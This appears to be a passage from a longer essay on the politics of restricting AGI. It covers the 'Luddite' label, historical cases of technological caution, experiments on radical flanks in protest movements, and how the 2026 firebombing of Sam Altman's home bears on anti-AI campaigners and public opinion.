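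People who warned about AI may have thought they still had something to lose by being called Luddites. Atkinson could say that Musk and Hawking were not personally Luddites because neither had asked for a halt, but he might have been less polite to someone who had. The accusation also gave researchers a reason to deny in public that they wanted to slow AI down, as Russell and Tegmark did. They may have been sincere, but a researcher who defends himself this way will find it harder to ask for a slowdown later, because his critics can say they were right about him.

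Russell and Tegmark did not stick to their denial. In March 2023, Tegmark's institute published the pause letter, which Russell and Musk both signed. They had probably changed their minds about what was needed, since AI had advanced much further by then and nobody had solved the control problem. An ITIF supporter might instead say the letter showed that the award, given seven years earlier, had gone to the right people.

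### The case from nuclear power, crops and medicine

People who use the word "Luddite" seriously have a reasonable argument that societies have repeatedly been too afraid of new technologies, that this fear did harm, and that AI may be the next case.

Andreessen calls the failure to build civilian nuclear power on a large scale "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society" of his lifetime. He blames the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that a technology should be shown to be safe before it is widely used, but offers no evidence that the principle was responsible. His claim that the failure did great harm is easier to defend. Coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting Chernobyl, so countries that burned coal instead of building reactors probably lost many lives.

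Russell uses the same history to argue the opposite. He blames the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima for the industry's decline, and notes that the net capacity added each year from 1991 to 2010 was about a tenth of what it had been just before Chernobyl. The two accounts are compatible, since the accidents caused the fear that stopped construction. But if Russell is right, people who wanted abundant nuclear power should have listened to more warnings before 1986.

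Genetically modified crops are a better example for the label's defenders, because no disaster on the scale of Chernobyl explains the fear of them. ITIF nominated the Center for Food Safety in 2015 for fighting such food. In 2000, developers announced the vitamin A rice that Joy mentioned in his essay. The Philippines approved it for commercial growing in 2021, but a court there withdrew the approval in 2024. Meanwhile, vitamin A deficiency has continued to blind large numbers of children every year. Opponents caused some of the delay, though another cause was that the first versions contained too little of the nutrient. The long American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which Grace cites, is at least as troubling.

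The harm done by delay is easy to overlook. Newspapers report on the victims of a reactor accident, but nobody can identify the child who would have kept her sight if a crop had been approved sooner. A regulator who wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to be too cautious. This is a reason to be suspicious of any proposal to delay a useful technology, including AI.

Pethokoukis, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, praised Andreessen's manifesto for affirming that it matters what people believe about technology and about their ability to use it wisely. On this view, a fearful, pessimistic public gets less innovation even if its government bans nothing. Atkinson was worried about the public mood, which explains why ITIF would attack scientists who had asked only for research.

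The argument's weakness is that it leaves out cases where caution was right. In 1960 an American drug reviewer, Frances Kelsey, declined to approve thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. Her decision kept the drug off the American market while it was causing severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. A fair list of past fears would include her concern about thalidomide along with opposition to nuclear power, but nobody has drawn up a list that would satisfy both sides.

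Even a very poor record of past warnings about technology would not settle whether to heed warnings about AI. If nineteen out of twenty past warnings were false, someone who knew nothing else about AI might give the present one a five per cent chance of being right, and a five per cent chance of extinction would justify a good deal of delay. A country that wrongly rejects nuclear power can build reactors later, but if AGI kills everyone, nobody can correct the mistake. The fact that no prediction of human extinction has ever come true is less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody would be alive to record one that had.

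### Argument or insult

"Luddite" is shorthand for an argument when the speaker can say which past fear they mean, what harm it did, and why AI is similar. An opponent can then dispute the history or the similarity. ITIF's claim that alarm would reduce funding met this standard, though the prediction turned out to be wrong. Andreessen's claim about nuclear power partly meets it. He names a case but does not explain why a reactor is a good guide to a machine that might outthink its makers.

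The word "Luddite" is only an insult when it attributes a person's opinion to a defect in the person. Etzioni said that people fear new technology because they don't know what it will do to them. This might be true of some people, but it could hardly be true of Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The explanation would also apply equally to every new technology, so it can't help anyone tell the dangerous ones from the safe ones.

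An advocate who wants only AGI restricted can answer the charge of Luddism by asking what else the critic thinks she would ban. If she supports nuclear power and genetically modified crops, as many pro-technology risk researchers do, her opposition to AGI cannot come from a general dislike of new technology, and the critic has to discuss AGI itself.

### Luddite as praise

Other people accept the name. The journalist Brian Merchant's *Blood in the Machine* (2023) retells the Luddites' story as a revolt against how employers used machines. In Scientific American's *What the Luddites Can Teach Us about AI*, he says they were technologists who objected to "specific machinery being used in specific ways".

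In an essay on the website of the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), one technology critic recalls telling audiences "don't worry, I'm not a Luddite" because it put them at ease, much as Joy had tried to do in 2000. After reading Merchant's book, the critic wondered whether the label fitted. The software developer Simon Willison had avoided the word because comparing critics of AI with Luddites seemed to him "an offensive, unproductive cheap shot", but an article on the subject persuaded him that the comparison was relevant and sympathetic (Willison, 2023, *26th September 2023*).

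If a Luddite is someone who opposes a particular machine for a stated reason, a person who wants to ban only AGI is a Luddite. This definition could help her, since the name would no longer suggest that she wants to dismantle industry.

But most of those reclaiming the word have other concerns. The Brookings commentary of October 2025 asks who controls AI, who profits and who pays. It tells policymakers to regulate the deployment of AI as well as its development, and criticizes journalists for spending too much time on benchmark scores. It does not mention extinction. Its authors might be content with a very powerful AI that was under democratic control and shared its profits fairly, but that arrangement would not make the AI safe if nobody knew how to control it. A ban on AGI would also not stop employers from monitoring their workers with existing software.

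Merchant has been openly suspicious of the catastrophists. In a 2023 *Los Angeles Times* column, he argued that apocalyptic warnings help AI companies sell their products, and the Republicans made a similar argument three years later. If his Luddites and MIRI formed an alliance, they would therefore distrust each other a fair amount.

The economist Robert Skidelsky is one of the few who have used the word "Luddite" in connection with catastrophe. In *How to Prevent an AI Apocalypse* (2024), he thought regulation alone was not enough and suggested that "neo-Luddism and redistribution" could give people the vocabulary to deal with the threat. Redistribution is a large addition to a proposal about preventing extinction. Many people who would vote to stop AGI would not vote for redistribution, and some of the early risk researchers were libertarians.

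The reclaimed name "Luddite" therefore seems more useful to people campaigning about work and power than to people who want to restrict only AGI. A campaigner for an AGI ban who adopted it would have to explain that the Luddites were not against technology, that her complaint is different from theirs, and probably that she does not intend to destroy property.

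## Whether violent or extreme allies cost restriction public support

Even campaigners who reject the name Luddite cannot stop violent people from agreeing with them that AGI should be banned. Researchers have tested in experiments how violent supporters affect a cause, but they studied movements older than the one against AGI.

### Experiments on radical and moderate groups

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the first group had a moderate or radical agenda and whether it used moderate or radical tactics. They described the second group, which was peaceful and fairly moderate, in the same words to everyone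 and measured what participants thought of it.

The radical tactics were unpleasant but much less extreme than murder. Animal rights activists blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. Climate activists damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. In the moderate versions, the activists held peaceful marches and teach-ins.

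Participants thought better of the moderate group if they had just read about radical tactics. The two experiments used different scales, so the table's last column divides each difference by the typical spread of the answers.

| Attitude to the moderate group | Other activists peaceful | Other activists radical | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights | 5.01 | 5.25 | 0.14 |
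| Support, climate | 69.3 | 73.2 | 0.14 |
| Identification, animal rights | 4.09 | 4.44 | 0.19 |
| Identification, climate | 53.8 | 59.0 | 0.17 |
| Willingness to act, climate | 48.9 | 53.1 | 0.13 |

These effects are small. With a difference of 0.14 standard deviations, if one person who had read about the radical tactics and one who had not were picked at random, the first would support the moderate group more about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if the tactics had no effect. The activists who used radical tactics lost far more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, support for them was about half a standard deviation lower than when they were peaceful.

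A radical agenda lowered support for the group that held it even more, by over a full standard deviation in the same experiment. This matters for restriction because some people may consider a worldwide end to AGI development radical even if its advocates behave politely. But one group's radical agenda hardly affected support for the moderate group. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public judges activists more by their actions than by their stated goals. This evidence suggests that Kaczynski's bombings might make a peaceful campaigner look more reasonable, but that his wish to abolish industry would not.

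The researchers explain the gain as a contrast effect. People who sign petitions look less extreme next to people who throw stones, so the public finds it easier to identify with them and then to support them. But if the public sees both groups as one movement, dislike of the stone-throwers may spread to the petitioners.

The experiments made the difference between the groups easy to see. Participants read about them one after the other, and nobody suggested that the groups were secretly allied. Simpson and colleagues expect the gain to shrink, and perhaps become a loss, if a movement's opponents persuade the public that its factions are one group. They did not test this situation, although it is the most likely one in a political fight over AGI.

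Two of the same researchers had published less encouraging results two years earlier. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to the psychology website Psyciencia. Participants read about protesters who behaved either moderately or in ways that people consider harmful or very disruptive, such as vandalising property or blocking a highway. The extreme protests lowered support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five.

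Protesters lost support even among people who sympathised with their cause, according to a Stanford Graduate School of Business account of the research. Liberals turned against anti-Trump protesters who blocked cars on their way to one of his campaign events, and conservatives turned against anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic. Participants thought the protesters' behaviour was immoral, which made them feel less connected to the protesters and therefore identify with them less.

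Both sets of experiments found that extreme tactics reduce support for the people who use them, but their results differ on whether support for the movement's aims also falls. Simpson and colleagues found no loss of support for wider aims, such as eating less meat or passing climate policies. This may be because their participants always read about a peaceful group too, so anyone disgusted by the radicals could sympathize with that group instead. If so, a movement benefits when the public knows its peaceful members before anyone commits violence in its name. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments were not designed to be compared.

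According to the Stanford account, an extreme protest is unlikely to change opinions on a cause whose morality people have long debated. Most people have only recently begun to think about AGI, so their opinions may be easier to change. Activists may also misjudge the risk that extreme action will reduce public support. In a pilot survey of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they tended to believe it would increase popular support.

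Grace had met people who dropped the idea of slowing AI because it made them think of terrorism. The experiments suggest that a peaceful campaign can keep public support despite that association, as long as the public can tell it apart from the extremists. They did not test the effect of an attempted murder, which is much more serious than any act the participants read about.

### The Heartland Institute's billboard

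In May 2012 the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank that disputes the dangers of climate change, put Kaczynski's face on a digital billboard beside a Chicago expressway, with the caption "I still believe in Global Warming. Do you?" Heartland planned similar billboards of the murderer Charles Manson and the Cuban leader Fidel Castro. It claimed in a press release that the most prominent believers in global warming were "murderers, tyrants, and madmen" rather than scientists.

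Heartland was trying to get the public to identify a movement with its worst supporter, a danger Simpson and colleagues later warned about. It did itself a good deal of harm. Although it took the billboard down within about a day, the insurer State Farm, the drinks company Diageo and others ended their support, and speakers withdrew from its climate conference. Staff who worked on insurance policy, and relied on insurers' money, left to found a separate think tank, the R Street Institute. Forecast the Facts, a group urging companies to boycott Heartland, estimated that Heartland had lost $825,000 in expected donations that year.

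The billboard did not cause all of Heartland's losses. Leaked documents had identified its donors that February, and General Motors had stopped giving money in March. The losses also don't show whether drivers who passed the billboard thought less of climate science afterward, since people could have been disgusted by the comparison and still remembered it.

The billboard's comparison between Kaczynski and people who believe in global warming was unusually weak. Kaczynski had not bombed anyone to prevent global warming, and the evidence for it came from climate scientists. Many of Heartland's donors, and most of their customers, presumably believed in global warming too. A critic who used Kaczynski's face to discredit an AGI ban might meet a similar reaction, at least from people who knew that the ban's advocates liked technology and had hurt nobody. The Heartland example is less reassuring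 about a violent person who really does share the advocates' reasons.

### Attacks on scientists before 2026

Kaczynski's choice of targets fits a campaign against industrial society much better than an attempt to prevent AGI. He did attack people who worked with computers. The first person he killed, Hugh Scrutton, owned a computer shop in Sacramento. Other bombs injured an engineering professor and a graduate student at Berkeley, a secretary at Vanderbilt University who opened a parcel addressed to a computer scientist, and Joy's friend Gelernter at Yale. In 1995 Kaczynski wrote to Gelernter that many people resented the way "techno-nerds" were changing the world. But he also attacked a geneticist, an airline president, an advertising executive and a timber lobbyist.

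In August 2011 a parcel bomb injured two academics at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City. A group calling itself Individuals Tending Toward the Wild claimed responsibility, praised Kaczynski and denounced nanotechnology. One of its reasons was the fear that tiny self-replicating machines might multiply until they destroyed all life. Drexler had described this danger in the 1980s, and Joy had brought it to a wide audience in *Wired*.

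The Mexican group therefore used a catastrophe argument that it had taken, directly or indirectly, from technology enthusiasts. But the group already opposed civilisation in general, so the argument only reinforced its position, much as the forecast about intelligent machines reinforced Kaczynski's. An advocate of narrow restrictions could still reply that her aim is different from the bombers'.

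### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, setting fire to a gate but injuring nobody. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Security staff there told investigators that he had threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside.

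Federal prosecutors charged the man accused of attacking Altman's home with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, which legally includes incendiary devices. He faces eight further charges under California law, including two of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. The San Francisco district attorney alleged that he tried to kill Altman and a security guard, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). On 5 May, he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson.

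The most recent report of the case, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), says that on 8 July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, which will determine only whether there is enough evidence for a trial. The defendant's public defender said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. The court also heard that he had a diagnosis that could make him eligible for diversion, which in California means treatment instead of prosecution, though his lawyers were not asking for it at that stage. In April the district attorney had said that she had seen no evidence of mental illness, and described him as someone who understood "what he believed his mission to be".

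The public knows about his motives mainly from a document that police say they found on him. An FBI agent described it in an affidavit supporting the federal charges (Villalobos (2026), in *Criminal Complaint*). One part, titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction", discussed the danger that AI poses to humanity. In another part, the writer said he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that anyone who advocated killing "must lead by example". Such an affidavit has to show only that an arrest is justified, and no jury had yet considered its claims.

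News reports can omit the qualifications in even a careful official statement. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) quoted the US attorney as saying that he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that it was meant to change public policy or coerce officials. The Associated Press story carried by OPB quoted the promise without the condition.

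Two days after the fire, two people allegedly shot at Altman's house from a car. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, called this a second attack but noted that it was unclear whether the pair had targeted Altman. Earlier that month, someone had fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data centre, and left a note that read "no data centers". Quiroz-Gutierrez connected these events to a general backlash against AI. But the Indianapolis note does not mention extinction, and someone who objects to a building in their city may have no view about AGI.

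### The suspect's links to PauseAI and Stop AI

Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack. PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages there and had never had a role in the group. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI said one had been flagged as "ambiguous". *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a message from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

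PauseAI and its largest single funder, the Future of Life Institute, condemned the attack. Elmore, whose group PauseAI US is a separate organisation, told Goldman that the suspect had used a global server rather than her group's channels, and that her group vets its volunteers. Reporters began asking her about him while she was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. She felt the group had been "really smeared" by the connection.

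Stop AI, which protests at the offices of AI companies, also condemned the attack and denied that the suspect had ever been a member. It said he had introduced himself on its public forum several months earlier and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When someone told him it would, he stopped posting.

This link is weak, because anyone can join a public chat server and 34 messages in two years is not many. Banning everyone who said it was time to act would have excluded many people who meant writing to their representatives. Stop AI enforced its forum's rule against violence, which probably ended its contact with him. Neither group could have known what he would do next.

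In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that one of Stop AI's founders had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025. Both founders had previously belonged to PauseAI, and Elmore says she threw them out because they wanted to break the law through civil disobedience.

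That history supports PauseAI's claim that it separates itself from people with more extreme methods, but it may not help much with the public, who would have to distinguish two groups with similar names, one of which came out of the other. Lawful protest, peaceful lawbreaking and violence are easy to tell apart in a psychologist's questionnaire, but a newspaper reader might remember only that someone from one of the anti-AI groups had threatened OpenAI.

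The defence and the prosecution also give accounts of the suspect that have different implications for the movement. His lawyer told reporters that he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI before a mental health crisis (Newsday, 2026). The lawyer thus links him to the peaceful campaign but attributes the violence to illness. If the district attorney is right that he was carrying out a mission, his beliefs matter more, and opponents of restriction will find him more useful.

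### Sharing a premise with an attacker

Advocates of restriction could easily distinguish themselves from Kaczynski because he wanted to get rid of modern technology and they wanted to stop only AGI. The 2026 suspect allegedly feared extinction from AI and targeted an AI company and its chief executive. Nothing in the charges suggests that he objected to medicine or electricity. If the document is his, he shared the advocates' premise that AGI could kill everyone, so they can't distinguish themselves from him by saying that he believed something else.

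Critics can therefore connect violence with restriction more directly than before. *Fortune*'s headline for an Associated Press report called the suspect "a 20-year-old AI doomer" (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*). People also use "doomer" for Yudkowsky and others who expect a catastrophe and want governments to prevent it. Heartland's billboard relied on a false suggestion to associate Kaczynski with climate scientists, but this headline made a similar association with a common slang word that was accurate if the allegations are true.

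An advocate can still reply that violence does not follow from the premise. Many people think murder is wrong even when the murderer expects good consequences. The expected consequences would also be bad, because killing one executive would leave the chips, the knowledge and the rival companies in place, and development would continue. Max More made a similar futility argument against relinquishment, but it works much better against assassination, because an assassin cannot offer the other developers a treaty. A lasting halt would need governments, which would be less willing to listen to a movement that frightened them.

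Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who criticises these groups, thinks the problem starts with the warnings themselves. She told Goldman that people like Yudkowsky have warned of approaching extinction so insistently that nobody should be surprised if a listener turns to "extreme action". She accepted that Elmore had never advocated violence, but said apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people even if nobody tells them to hurt anyone.

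This may be true even if the warnings are accurate, because a true statement can push an unstable person towards violence. But if AGI is likely to kill everyone, people need to know, even if one listener in a million might react by committing a crime. The objection is stronger against warnings worded like "Everyone will die within a few years and nobody is doing anything", which leave a frightened person with nothing to do. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that her group's nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". One case isn't enough to tell whether she or Weiss-Blatt is right about the usual effect, and both effects could be real.

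Hours after the attack on his house, Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". The response was generous, but he treated rhetoric and firebombing as parts of one problem, which is roughly Weiss-Blatt's view too.

### Fear of technology and support for violence

A 2026 study of American adults in *Terrorism and Political Violence* found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence. Jordyn Abrams quotes the finding in her article for GNET. Critics of restriction could reasonably cite it, since it suggests that the people most afraid of technology are more willing than others to approve of violence.

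The association between fear of technology and support for violence is limited evidence against a campaign to restrict AGI. It does not show that the fear causes the support, since people who distrust institutions or feel that their lives are getting worse might be more inclined to both. Fear of technology is also much broader than fear of AGI. It can include worries about surveillance or losing a job, and many people who want to restrict AGI otherwise like technology.

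Approving of violence in a survey is also different from committing it. Sean Westwood and colleagues showed in 2022 that vague questions and inattentive respondents had made earlier surveys exaggerate American support for political violence. Careless answers distort a comparison between fearful and unfearful people less than they distort an overall percentage, but a small group who tick the extreme option for everything could still make two attitudes look related. Even if the association is real and causal, almost no one who fears technology will ever attack anyone.

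Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath, studied violent anti-technology extremists in *Stop the Machines* (2025). According to GNET's summary, he found anti-technology currents in insurrectionary anarchism, eco-extremism and eco-fascism. Their members hate technology for different reasons, but they share Kaczynski's theory that it is a single system, and they want to dismantle all of it.

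On that description, PauseAI and MIRI are not anti-technology extremists, because they reject both that theory and the violence. Lubrano made the same distinction after the attack on Altman's home, telling Goldman that it is easy to conflate people who want to eradicate technology by force with people who want regulation or a pause. The 2026 suspect does not fit the distinction neatly, because he allegedly used violence but has not been shown to want to dismantle everything. Abrams handles such cases by placing anti-technology violence on a scale, with people who want to destroy the industrial system at one end and people who attack particular targets out of concern about AI further along.

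Lubrano advised people to engage with anti-AI groups and not dismiss them as technophobes. He thought the Luddites had turned to violence because nobody listened to their complaints, and that ignoring people now could lead a few of them to act more extremely. He added that it would be wrong to blame violence on the groups' existence. His advice is sensible as far as it goes, but the reason to listen to people who want to stop AGI is that they might be right. A government should not adopt a policy because it fears that the policy's supporters will otherwise become violent, since that would reward the threat.

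### Polls, bills and elections around April 2026

Restriction was already popular before the attack. In April 2023, shortly after the open letter, YouGov found that 69 per cent of American adults supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In a survey commissioned by the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025, 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe. The institute campaigns for such restrictions, and most respondents had probably not thought much about the subject, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Still, the polls suggest that a ban on AGI seems less radical to the public than it did to the extropians.

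A Stanford University report published three days after the fire provides only a baseline for judging the attack's effect, because its figures are for 2025. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it found that 64 per cent of Americans were nervous about AI products, compared with 52 per cent across all the countries surveyed. Nervousness about AI is also not the same as support for stopping it.

Public opinion of AI did not recover after the attack. In November 2026 Abrams described it as souring and linked to a news report from August about how little people trusted AI and the companies that make it. One might have expected opinion of AI to improve if the attack had led the public to see people who fear AI as dangerous cranks. But people can come to dislike AI more while also trusting its opponents less, so general attitudes to AI don't show whether trust in its opponents fell.

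A better test would be to ask similar samples the same question about a pause just before and just after 10 April. Even then, a modest loss of support would be hard to detect. Suppose the attack reduced support by 0.14 standard deviations, an effect the same size as the one Simpson and colleagues found but in the opposite direction. A policy with 50 per cent support would fall to about 44 per cent. Two polls of 1,000 people each can easily differ by four points by chance, so a somewhat smaller loss would be hard to distinguish from chance. Over several months, new AI models and worries about jobs would also have changed opinion, so nobody could be sure what had caused a shift.

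Politicians who favoured restriction did not retreat after the attack. Sanders had proposed his moratorium on data centres in March 2026, before the attack. In September, five months after it, he and Casar introduced the much broader ban on superintelligence. In *Freeze AI!*, published in *The Nation* that month, Lovely (2026) also called on people to stop the companies that he thinks are racing to replace them. If the charge of encouraging violence worked, these people would be easy to intimidate with it, but they asked for more than they had before.

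This is weak evidence that the attack did not hurt them. Neither bill had become law by early December, but a ban on superintelligence would have had trouble in that Congress even without the attack. Sanders is also a poor guide to other politicians, since he has spent decades supporting causes his colleagues considered extreme. A cautious member of Congress who decided in April not to support a moratorium would have had no reason to announce that decision.

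Election results are also hard to interpret. In early April, voters in a town of 12,000 people near St Louis removed every incumbent on the ballot for the town council after the council approved a data centre. The shooting in Indianapolis happened at about the same time, so the vote suggests that peaceful opposition to data centres could win elections even while someone elsewhere was using violence for the same end. But many of the voters may not have heard about the shooting, and they were deciding about land, water and electricity in their own town. The congressional elections in November are an even worse test of the attack's effect, because candidates stood on many issues and seven months had passed.

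Lovely's model for an AI campaign was the nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s, which called for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The comparison is useful because opponents also tried to discredit the freeze by association. The proposal came out of left-wing antiwar groups, and in late 1982 President Reagan suggested that Soviet agents had helped to promote it. The campaign still won most of its local referendums, including early ones in Massachusetts districts that Reagan had carried. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the freeze never became policy.

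The freeze had no violent wing, so its success does not show that a movement can keep public support after an attempted murder. But its supporters included retired admirals and Catholic bishops, and few people could believe that they were working for Moscow. The employees of AI companies who endorsed the Sanders–Casar ban may help the case for restriction in a similar way, because it is hard to persuade people that a safety researcher at OpenAI is a violent extremist.
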